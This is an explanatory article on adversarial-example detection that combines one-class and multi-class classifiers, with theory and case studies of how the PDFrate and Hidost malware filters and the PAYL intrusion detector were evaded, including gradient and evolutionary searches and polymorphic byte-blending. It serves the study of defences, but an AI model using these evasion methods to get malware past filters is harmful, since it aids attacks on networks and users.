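# Detecting Adversarial Examples by Combining One-Class and Multi-Class Classifiers

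## One-class and multi-class classifiers and the attacks on them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as emails or images, into categories using a rule learned from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. One defence pairs the classifier with a one-class classifier, which learns from examples of a single category and rejects inputs that do not resemble them. Since 2015 researchers have built several such combinations, the most explicit of which is called the "one-and-a-half-class" (1.5-class) detector.

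In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) ran a PDF containing malware through PDFrate, a filter that scores PDFs from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious). The file scored 0.998. After their search program inserted pages from a harmless PDF, the score fell to 0.43, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the filter let the file through. The malware still worked. The researchers checked this by opening their edited files in a virtual machine with an old version of Acrobat Reader and watching the network activity.

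The original file had no fonts and the edited one had 70, and this change affected the score more than any other. Most of the malware in PDFrate's training data contained no fonts because its writers had not included any text, while almost every ordinary PDF has some. The absence of fonts was therefore good evidence of malware in the training set, but any attacker can easily add them. Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of search on 500 malicious PDFs and got all 500 past PDFrate. They also got all 500 past Hidost, a second filter designed to resist evasion.

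### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

PDFrate works on a feature vector, a list of numbers extracted from the file. In the open-source re-implementation that the researchers attacked, the vector has 135 entries, including the number of fonts, the file size and the positions of various objects. Hidost uses 6,087 entries, each 1 if a particular structural path occurs in the file and 0 if it doesn't. Each file is a point in a feature space with one dimension per entry, and editing the file moves that point.

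The classifier turns the point into a score. PDFrate's score is the fraction of its 1,000 decision trees that classify the file as malicious. Whoever runs the filter picks a threshold, and the decision boundary is the surface where the score equals that threshold. PDFrate's designers reported that any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gives about the same accuracy, since most files score very close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.2 would have caught the file that scored 0.43. But the search stopped as soon as a file scored below 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show how much lower the score could have gone.

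A classifier with more than two classes usually computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) points out that this divides the entire feature space into non-overlapping regions. Every possible input therefore gets a class, including inputs that look like nothing in the training data.

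### Two kinds of support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard way to draw a boundary between two classes. It looks for the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training points, and pays a penalty for points that end up inside the margin or on the wrong side. Only those points and the ones exactly on the margin matter to the final rule, and they are the support vectors. In the notation of scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, a page from the manual of a widely used Python library, the score of a new input $x$ is

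$$g(x)=\sum_{i\in SV} y_i\,\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x)+b$$

Here the $x_i$ are the support vectors, $y_i$ is $+1$ for a malicious example and $-1$ for a legitimate one, the $\alpha_i$ are positive weights and $b$ is a constant. Training sets the weights and the constant. The kernel $K$ measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$K(x_i,x)=\exp\left(-\gamma\,\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2\right)$$

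The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how quickly it falls, and scikit-learn's *RBF SVM parameters* likens it to the inverse of a support vector's radius of influence. At a distance of 3, the kernel is about 0.41 if $\gamma=0.1$ and about 0.0001 if $\gamma=1$. A large $\gamma$ therefore narrows the kernel and lets the boundary bend around individual training points, while a small $\gamma$ gives a smoother boundary.

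Far from all the training data, every kernel term is nearly zero, so the score is approximately $b$. The classifier still returns an answer there, but that answer depends only on the sign of $b$, which was fitted to separate points elsewhere.

The one-class SVM does without the second class. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set the problem up as follows: given samples from some source, find a simple region such that a new sample from the same source falls outside it with probability at most $\nu$ (nu), a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks in advance. The score looks much like the previous one:

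$$f(x)=\sum_{i\in SV}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x)-\rho$$

All the kernel terms now count towards acceptance, and the model accepts $x$ only if their sum reaches the offset $\rho$. Far from the data, the sum approaches zero, so the score approaches $-\rho$ and the model rejects the input. A detector's acceptance region is the set of inputs it treats as legitimate, and here that region stays close to the training samples.

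Nu caps the share of training samples that the model can reject. scikit-learn's *OneClassSVM* example has five training values: 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1. With nu at its default of 0.5, the model accepts the middle three and rejects 0 and 1, which is 40% of the training data. A detector that rarely rejects legitimate inputs needs a much lower nu.

Gamma is harder to choose. This model usually uses the RBF kernel, but there is no exact formula for the kernel's width, according to scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*. The choice matters a lot because nu limits the share of training samples the model refuses, but not necessarily the share of new ones. If gamma is very large, the model accepts only inputs very close to a training point and refuses nearly every new legitimate input, however small nu is. A two-class SVM can use errors on both classes to choose gamma, but a one-class model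 has no malicious examples to check against. This is also part of the reason it tends to be less accurate on kinds of attack already collected.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder gives a one-class score by another route. It is a neural network in two halves: an encoder $E$ that compresses the input into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder $D$ that rebuilds the input from that list. Training on a single class adjusts both halves until the rebuilt inputs are close to the originals. The score is the reconstruction error,

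$$r(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

and the detector refuses an input when the error exceeds a threshold. A designer might set the threshold so that 99% of held-out legitimate inputs fall below it. The idea is that the short list has room only for the regularities of the training class, so an input without those regularities comes back distorted.

This is weaker than the guarantee from the one-class SVM with an RBF kernel, because training pushes the reconstruction error to be small on familiar inputs but doesn't force it to be large on unfamiliar ones. For example, a linear autoencoder projects its input onto a flat subspace, so it perfectly reconstructs any point in that subspace, however far it is from the training samples.

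### Two meanings of "closed"

Researchers use the word "closed" for two largely unrelated properties. A closed-set decision must name a known class. For example, a digit recogniser with ten outputs and no way to decline will label a photograph of a shoe as a digit. A system with rejection can instead refuse to assign the input to any class. Miller and colleagues consider this option essential for authentication, where the system decides whether to let someone into a building.

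A closed region is an acceptance region of limited extent, so inputs far from the training data fall outside it. The one-class SVM with an RBF kernel has a closed region. The linear autoencoder can also reject inputs, but its acceptance region is not closed.

An ordinary multi-class classifier usually lacks closed regions, largely because it makes closed-set decisions, assigning every input to a known class. If a finite number of regions fill an unbounded space, at least one of them must be unbounded. In a two-class RBF SVM, the sign of $b$ determines which class is assigned to points far from the training data, and it may well be the legitimate one. Image space is bounded because pixel values have a fixed range, but it still has vast areas with no training data, which the classifier must divide among the known classes. A 1.5-class detector aims to put a closed region around the legitimate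 class while keeping most of the two-class model's accuracy.

### Attackers and their methods

An evasion attack changes an input at test time without changing the training data. Such attacks predate the interest in neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter.

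*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes two attackers who differ in what they know. An attacker with perfect knowledge has access to the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. An attacker with limited knowledge has the features and the type of classifier, but not the trained model or its training data. This attacker collects similar data, uses the real system to label it, trains a substitute on those labels and attacks the substitute. An attack computed against one model and then tried on another is called a transferred attack.

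In both cases the attacker wants the lowest possible score for a malicious input $x^0$ without changing it too much:

$$\min_x\; g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^0)\le d_{\max}$$

The usual method is projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. If the new point is further than $d_{\max}$ from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted zone (the projection). The attacker repeats this process until the score stops falling. With images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel or the Euclidean length of the whole change. Against a multi-class model, the attacker can maximise the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class.

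Biggio and colleagues tested this attack on PDF malware, using counts of about 100 keywords as features. They allowed the attacker only to add keywords, since deleting content can break a file. A linear SVM almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached the upper limit, then moved on to the next. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had limited knowledge and used a substitute model trained on 100 files instead of the real one.

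The neural networks in that experiment looked much more robust because their score was almost flat around most of the malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that drew the attack towards known legitimate files, it evaded the same networks far more often.

An attack also doesn't strictly need gradients. PDFrate's trees have none, and Xu and colleagues used an evolutionary search that needs only the classifier's score. The search makes random edits to files, discards those that no longer do harm, keeps the lowest-scoring of the rest, and repeats.

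### Measuring a detector

The two most important measures for a detector are the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags or rejects, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the system misclassifies and does not reject. Some papers instead count an attack as a success whenever the predicted class changes, even if a detector would have stopped the input.

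Neither number means much alone, since a detector that rejects everything has an attack success rate of zero. Researchers therefore fix a low false positive rate before comparing detectors, because legitimate inputs vastly outnumber malicious ones in most applications. Suppose a mail system handles a million files a day and 1,000 of them are malicious. At a false positive rate of 5%, it raises about 50,000 false alarms a day. At 0.5%, it still raises about 5,000, or five for every malicious file. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that malware classifiers often have conservative thresholds for this reason. Biggio and colleagues used 0.5% in their PDF tests. Each of their test sets held 500 files, roughly half of them benign, so 0.5% comes to about one file, and the setting is less precise than it sounds even after averaging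 over five splits.

High accuracy on held-out data does not show that a classifier will withstand attacks. Standard testing assumes that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the collected ones, but Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) stress in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* that an adaptive attacker deliberately breaks this assumption.

A test against an existing attack is better, but it can mislead badly, and Hidost is a good example. Its designers, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, tried what they considered the strongest conceivable mimicry attack on it, and the number of malicious files it missed, out of 5,000, rose from 28 to 30. They suspected that the nonlinear RBF kernel was protecting it. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation: the attack was of a kind that suits linear classifiers, and its failure revealed very little about attacks built for nonlinear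 ones. The results of Xu and colleagues point the same way. When they took the files that had evaded PDFrate and transferred them to Hidost, the attack worked for 2 of the 500 original malware samples. When they aimed the search at Hidost directly, it worked for all 500, in about two days on one desktop computer. (Transfer in the other direction, from Hidost to PDFrate, worked for 388.)

An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence and aims it at the whole system, including the detector. The attacker may know only that a detector exists, and an attack that uses every weight of the classifier is still not adaptive if it ignores the detector. Miller and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks "reactive", accept that these attacks have beaten many defences, but doubt that a real attacker would often have full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. That doubt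 is fair for the most extreme case, but the search that defeated Hidost needed only a rough idea of the features and a score for each file it submitted. Xu and colleagues concede that hiding the scores would have made the search much harder, perhaps infeasible.

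## Theory: why forced choices invite evasion and what a closed region changes

Standard training aims to minimize risk, which is the average loss on inputs from the same source as the training data. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the error rate. A region of the feature space can't add more to the error rate than the share of inputs that fall in it. If one input in a million lands in some region, mislabelling the whole region adds at most one error per million inputs, and a training set of 5,000 files will usually contain no inputs from that region. Minimizing risk therefore has almost no effect on which label an unpopulated region gets, even if such regions make up most of the space.

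Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2015), in *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks*, build their case for the 1.5-class detector on this indifference. They represent the attacker by a function $a$ that turns each malicious input $x$ into an altered version $a(x)$ and leaves legitimate inputs alone. For a classifier $f$ with loss $\ell$, the added risk under attack is

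$$R_{\text{ts}}(f)-R_{\text{tr}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\{\ell(y,f(a(x)))-\ell(y,f(x))\}$$

where $R_{\text{tr}}$ is the risk before the attack and $R_{\text{ts}}$ the risk at test time. The legitimate inputs cancel out, which leaves the rise in the evasion rate, weighted by how common malicious inputs are. Suppose half of all inputs are malicious and the attack raises the share that gets through from 2% to 62%. The overall error rate then rises by 30 percentage points, although the classifier hasn't changed.

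Biggio and colleagues illustrate evasion with a single feature. Legitimate inputs lie below zero and malicious ones above it, so a boundary at zero separates them perfectly. The attack shifts the malicious inputs downwards, and some cross the boundary. The best boundary for the attacked data is a little below zero, where it rejects a few legitimate inputs but catches many more attacks. With more features, the designer can also label as malicious every region with almost no training data. This leaves fewer regions where an attack can pass as legitimate, and it should cause few false positives because few legitimate inputs fall there. Biggio and colleagues expect the problem to be worst in high-dimensional spaces, where the empty regions that a classifier treats as legitimate can be much larger.

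The case for something like a one-class model requires no detailed assumptions about how attackers behave, only that malicious inputs may appear anywhere with some non-zero probability. Suppose the two classes are equally common and malicious inputs have a density of at least $c$ throughout a large range of feature values. The rule with the fewest errors accepts $x$ only where the legitimate density exceeds the malicious density, so within that range the legitimate density must exceed $c$. The rule therefore rejects inputs in that range that are far from the legitimate data, where the legitimate density is too low.

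The argument covers only moves into empty regions, because relabelling those regions does not stop $a(x)$ from landing among the legitimate data. Biggio and colleagues also leave a formal account of the trade-off between accuracy and security to future work, so their claim that the trade-off is a good one rests on their spam and PDF experiments.

### Open space risk

The same problem arises in image recognition without an attacker. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a linear SVM trained to separate dogs from frogs and birds. The SVM labels a raccoon a dog because the raccoon falls on the dog side of the separating plane.

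Scheirer and colleagues call the space far from the known samples open space. They define open space risk as the fraction of the accepted volume that lies there:

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 where the recogniser accepts and 0 elsewhere, $O$ is the open space, and $S_o$ is a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training samples. They propose choosing the $f$ that minimises $R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the ordinary error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight.

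For a linear classifier the risk is easy to approximate. Put the training samples in a ball of radius $r_y$, put that inside a larger ball of radius $r_o$ with the same centre, and count the shell between them as open space. In $d$ dimensions the volume of a ball grows with the $d$-th power of its radius, so the risk of accepting a half-space is about

$$1-\left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

If the outer radius is twice the inner one, the share of the outer ball's volume that lies outside the inner ball is 0.75 in two dimensions and 0.999 in ten. With the 135 features of the PDFrate re-implementation, it is practically 1. Nearly all of the region that a linear classifier accepts in such a space is empty.

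Training on one class doesn't necessarily fix this. Scheirer and colleagues note that a one-class SVM with a linear kernel still accepts a half-space. Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second, parallel plane and accepts only the slab between the two. They put the slab's open space risk at zero because its share of the ball shrinks toward zero as the ball grows. This compares the slab with the whole ball. The formula above compares it with the accepted volume, and by that measure the slab would do hardly better than the half-space. The slab is also not a closed region, because it extends to infinity in every direction parallel to the planes. An attacker can aim for a thin slab, even though a raccoon is unlikely to land in it by accident.

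### Confidence far from the training data

One might hope to keep an ordinary classifier and simply refuse inputs on which its confidence is low. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this fails for a very common kind of neural network. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

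$$\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and within each piece every one of these scores is a linear function plus a constant. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one piece and stays in it. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence approaches 1. For example, if two scores start equal and the gap between them grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at a distance of 10 and 99.995% at a distance of 100.

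The result holds for almost every direction, provided no piece gives two classes the same linear part. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition. Dividing all the scores by a constant before the softmax is a standard way to make networks less confident, but the result still holds for inputs that lie further out.

They also proved the opposite for RBF networks, whose scores are weighted sums of the kernels from the RBF SVM. Far from the data, every score goes to zero, so with $K$ classes every confidence goes to $1/K$. With $\gamma=1$, ten classes, and kernel weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, an input 2.2 away from every training sample gets a confidence between 9% and 11% for each class. A confidence threshold on this model therefore produces a closed region, even though the model was trained on all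 ten classes. Together with the linear one-class SVM, this suggests the kernel does more to close the region than one-class training does.

The ReLU theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't be moved indefinitely along a straight line. Hein and colleagues could still produce noise images that networks classified with high confidence. They first trained networks with a penalty for confidence on noise images, but the networks remained highly confident on other images very close to the noise. They then searched near each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalised confidence on that image instead. This worked much better, and it also lowered confidence on unrelated image collections and, in some cases, on adversarial examples. The error rate on the original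 task was similar.

### A worked example

None of this shows how far an attacker has to move a sample. In an example with two features, the legitimate data lie near $(0,0)$ and a malicious sample is at $(4,0)$. A linear classifier accepts an input if $x_1-x_2\le 2$. The alternatives are a one-class model that accepts inputs in a disc around the origin, with a radius of 1.5 or 3, and a combination that accepts only inputs that are in the larger disc and that the linear classifier also accepts.

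| Acceptance region | Nearest accepted point | Distance from (4, 0) | If features can only increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | (3, 1) | 1.41 | (4, 2), at distance 2 |
| Disc of radius 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 2.50 | Unreachable |
| Disc of radius 3 | (3, 0) | 1.00 | Unreachable |
| Disc of radius 3 and line | (2.87, 0.87) | 1.43 | Unreachable |

The line accepts inputs as far away as $(100,98)$, which either disc excludes. But an attacker who starts at $(4,0)$ and can move freely doesn't need to go that far. The small disc increases the minimum distance the attacker must move from 1.41 to 2.5. The large disc combined with the line increases it by only about 1%, and only because the nearest point on the line, $(3,1)$, happens to lie just outside the disc. If the large disc had a radius of 3.2, it would contain that point and the combination would not increase the distance at all.

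A small disc is practical only if the legitimate data are compact, because otherwise it rejects too many legitimate inputs. Suppose each feature of the legitimate data follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A disc of radius 1.5 then rejects 32% of legitimate inputs, and the radius has to grow to 3 to bring this down to 1.1%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the disc of radius 1.5 rejects only 1.1% of them.

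One-class training also takes no account of where the attacks are. It would choose the same disc if the malicious sample were at $(40,0)$. If the legitimate data happen to spread out towards $(4,0)$, the boundary spreads with them and may be loosest exactly where the attacks lie. Two-class training does use the malicious sample to place its line, and this is the reason for keeping it in a combined detector. (A disc is also convex, which makes it easier for an attacker to find a cheap evasion by submitting queries.)

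In some cases the attacker can only increase the features, for example because deleting content would break a PDF. Adding 2 to $x_2$ still gets the sample past the line, and would also get it into a slab such as $-2\le x_1-x_2\le 2$. But $x_1$ can't fall below 4, so every reachable point is at least 4 from the origin and outside both discs, which means the closed region protects completely against this sample.

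This protection works only if a feature is already too high for the legitimate region and the attacker can't reduce it. Xu and colleagues' PDF instead had too few fonts, so adding some moved it towards the legitimate data.

### A game between the learner and the adversary

A designer who can't predict the attacks can look for the detector with the best worst case. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, treat this as a two-player game. To set aside the problem of estimating from samples, they assume that the learner knows the distribution $P$ of legitimate inputs exactly. The learner chooses, for every possible input $\omega$, a probability $r(\omega)$ of rejecting it. The adversary, who may know both $P$ and $r$, then chooses a distribution $Q$ of attacks from an allowed set $\mathcal{Q}$. The learner solves

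$$\max_{r:\;\rho(r,P)\le\delta}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\rho(r,Q),\qquad \rho(r,D)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim D}[r(\omega)]$$

Here $\rho(r,P)$ is the false positive rate, $\delta$ is its permitted maximum, and $\rho(r,Q)$ is the share of attacks that the detector rejects.

If the adversary can choose any distribution, the detector can do no better than ignore its input. A deterministic detector always accepts at least one input, so the adversary can use that input every time and avoid detection. A randomised detector can reject every input with probability $\delta$, including legitimate ones, so with a false positive rate of 5% it catches 5% of attacks.

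El-Yaniv and Nisenson therefore require the attacks to differ from legitimate use by at least some amount $\Lambda$. One of their measures of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}\ge\Lambda$$

The order of $Q$ and $P$ matters. If they were swapped, the adversary could satisfy the constraint by almost never using some input that legitimate users produce, and still concentrate on inputs the detector accepts.

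A small example shows why randomising can help. Suppose three inputs have legitimate probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $\Lambda = \log_2 20 \approx 4.32$. The adversary then has to put all the weight on one of the two rare inputs. A deterministic detector can reject only one of them without exceeding a false positive rate of $\delta$, so the adversary uses the other and always succeeds. A randomised detector can reject each rare input half the time, which gives the same false positive rate but makes the attack fail half the time.

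For the general constrained game, El-Yaniv and Nisenson give a linear program that finds the best rejection probabilities. They also show that the best attack uses at most two inputs, unless the detector is so weak that the constraint makes no difference. If the attack uses two, one is rare and the other is common among legitimate users. They simulated the game with 50 possible inputs, a false positive rate of 5% and 50 random distributions for each value of $\Lambda$. Randomised and deterministic detectors both did badly when $\Lambda$ was small. As $\Lambda$ grew, the randomised detectors missed significantly fewer attacks than the deterministic ones, but this advantage disappeared once $\Lambda$ was large enough.

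Most one-class methods try to reject the least probable inputs first. In this game, that is the best deterministic strategy if the adversary has enough freedom, which roughly means that any attack could shift probability from common inputs to rarer ones. The strategy can fail against an intruder who imitates legitimate users. Suppose the legitimate probabilities are 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, the limit $\delta$ is 0.1, and the attack uses the same inputs with probabilities 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97. The detector can reject either of the first two inputs but not both, and it catches twice as many attacks by rejecting the more common one (2% instead of 1%). El-Yaniv and Nisenson think imitation is more likely, since a sophisticated intruder would watch legitimate users first.

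They also use ordinary two-class training for one-class detection. Their algorithm generates an artificial second class, spread evenly over the small cells of the feature space that contain training samples, and trains a two-class classifier to tell the real data from the artificial data. With a suitable threshold, the classifier converges to rejecting the low-density regions as the sample grows. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest placing a one-class model, trained on legitimate emails, behind a two-class spam filter to check whatever the filter lets through. This is close to the 1.5-class detector that Biggio and colleagues named five years later.

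The game's limit of one attempt per decision matters a lot for randomised detectors. In the three-input case, an attacker who submits the same input ten times succeeds at least once with probability 99.9%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, a 2023 paper, reports that randomness can make defences more vulnerable to repeated attacks and is often unnecessary for robustness. It recommends avoiding randomness wherever possible.

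Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Randomization matters*, proving that in a different game a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their method kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples. Whether randomising helps probably depends on what the attacker needs. A spammer who sends one message to a million mailboxes cares about the average success rate, which randomising can reduce, but someone who needs to get a single piece of malware into a network can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

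### Is detecting attacks easier than classifying them?

A detector only has to refuse an altered image, not work out its true class. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector can withstand alterations at most twice as large as those a classifier with unlimited computing time can withstand. Many researchers had assumed that detection was much easier.

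In his definition, a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input $x$ with true class $y$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either answers $y$ or rejects. Rejecting the unaltered $x$ counts as a failure, so a detector can't do well by refusing everything. Let $\beta$ be the share of inputs on which the detector fails this test. Tramèr constructs from it a classifier, with no option to reject, that fails on at most a share $\beta$ of inputs at distance $\epsilon/2$:

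$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}})=\beta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R^{\epsilon/2}_{\text{adv}}(f_{\text{clf}})\le\beta$$

The classifier runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the detector accepts, and returns that input's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

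To see why this works, take an $x$ on which the detector is robust and a point $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. The search always finds an input that the detector accepts, because $x$ is itself one within reach. Any input it finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so the detector must have labelled it $y$. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

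Tramèr also proved the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within $\epsilon/2$. This lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, because the detector also rejects those that lie near a boundary.

The constructed classifier is too inefficient to use in practice, because searching for an input that a neural network accepts is an intractable optimisation problem. But the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that the available evidence suggests data, not computing power, is the main limit on robust classifiers. So if a detector implies an implausibly good classifier, he takes that as a reason to doubt the detector.

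He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best then known. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes with a Euclidean length of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Another had reportedly good results on handwritten digits against changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks. Results for defences with mathematically guaranteed robustness closely match the theorem. The best classifier had 39% robust accuracy at a maximum change of 4/255 per pixel, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

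*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) later made the converse construction practical for networks with a known limit on how fast their scores can change as the input moves. Its detector rejects an input if the top class's lead is small enough for an attack of size $\epsilon$ to have produced it. This provably catches every successful attack up to that size, but the false positive rate rises with $\epsilon$ because the detector must reject a wider band around the boundary.

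Tramèr's theorem fits spam and malware filters less well. It requires a true metric, in which the distance from $x$ to $\hat{x}$ equals the distance back. An attacker who can only add content can't undo a change, so the increase-only case in the worked example falls outside the theorem. A malware filter also usually blocks rejected files just as it blocks malicious ones. For malicious files, there is then no separate true class to recover, so detection and classification are the same task at the same distance.

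The theorem also covers only inputs within a fixed distance of real ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for arbitrary test inputs that guarantees both few errors on them and few rejections of inputs from the training distribution. It works for any family of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, a measure of the family's complexity. However, the algorithm needs the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, including the attacks, before it decides which ones to reject. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) argues that guarantees this general require both the option to reject and access to the test inputs.

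Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, note that the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues did poorly with deep networks under strong attacks. For attacks of limited size, they combined the same two ingredients, rejection and adaptation to the test inputs, with Tramèr's converse construction. They obtained 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. These guarantees don't carry over to the 1.5-class detector of Biggio and colleagues, because it stays fixed after training.

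## How one-class detectors have been evaded on their own

Network intrusion detection was an early test of one-class models against attackers who adapt. Many intrusion detection systems look for signatures, which are byte sequences taken from known attacks. Attackers evade them with polymorphic code, which encrypts itself differently in each copy, so it has no fixed signature. But the copies still look different from normal traffic, so a one-class model of normal traffic should catch them.

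PAYL, from Columbia University, is a model of this kind. It measures how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in a packet's payload (the data the packet carries) and compares the result with a profile of normal packets of similar length. Perdisci, Gu and Lee, in *Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection*, write its score as

$$\Delta(z)=\sum_{i}\frac{|z_i-\phi_i|}{\sigma_i+s}$$

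Here $z_i$ is the share of byte value $i$ in the payload, $\phi_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that share in normal traffic, and $s$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. PAYL raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, so it accepts only packets within a closed region around the average packet. A two-byte version does the same with the 65,536 possible pairs of adjacent bytes.

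### Blending into normal traffic

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues showed in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (2006) how to give an attack the byte frequencies of normal traffic. They assume the attacker already controls a computer that communicates with the target, and knows PAYL's algorithm but not its trained profile. The attacker records some normal packets and runs the same training on them to get an approximate profile. The attacker then uses a substitution table to replace each byte value in the attack code with one common in normal traffic, and adds padding to correct the remaining differences. On arrival, a short decryptor strips the padding and reverses the substitution. The decryptor, the table and the code that exploits the vulnerability travel unencrypted, so the attacker subtracts their bytes from the profile before choosing the substitutions.

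The amount of padding depends on the most overused byte. If byte value $i$ has a share $\hat f_i$ in the substituted code and $f_i$ in normal traffic, an exact match requires the code to grow by at least a factor of

$$\kappa=\max_i\frac{\hat f_i}{f_i}$$

Suppose normal traffic is 30% *a*, 40% *b* and 30% *c*, and the attack code is eight bytes long, with four *p* and four *q*. The attacker replaces every *p* with *b*, half the *q*s with *a* and the other half with *c*. The code now has two *a*, four *b* and two *c*, so *b* makes up 50% of it instead of 40%. To bring *b* down to 40%, the attacker must lengthen the code by a factor of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, to ten bytes. Adding one *a* and one *c* gives the normal frequencies.

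Fogla and colleagues trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their department, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker traffic from a fifteenth day. The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets to learn a usable single-byte profile and 18 to 40 to learn a two-byte one. The attack exploited a flaw in Windows Media Services and carried 558 bytes of code.

Single-byte PAYL could detect ordinary polymorphic attacks with very few false alarms. With packets of 1,460 bytes, every attack from CLET, an existing tool that pads its code but doesn't substitute bytes, scored at least 355, above the threshold of 243 that gave a false positive rate of 0.01%. A blended attack scored below that threshold using a single packet. Lowering the threshold to 74.5 raised the false positive rate to 10% and forced the attacker to spread the code over three packets, which left more room for padding in each.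 This was almost no extra burden for the attacker, because the exploit had to send about 10 KB of data anyway to overflow a buffer.

The two-byte version was only slightly harder to evade. Finding a one-for-one substitution that produces only pairs seen in normal traffic is NP-complete in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. But the attacker can tolerate a few unusual pairs, and a simple greedy algorithm was good enough. Normal packets also scored higher on this version, so it needed much higher thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1%, two packets of 1,460 bytes were enough to evade it.

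PAYL's closed region excluded packets whose byte frequencies were far from normal. But a huge number of different payloads, including working attacks, can have the same byte frequencies as normal packets. Attackers can also easily raise or lower a byte value's relative frequency, even if they can only add bytes, because padding lowers the relative frequency of every value it leaves out. A closed region's protection against increase-only changes therefore does not apply here.

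### An ensemble of one-class SVMs

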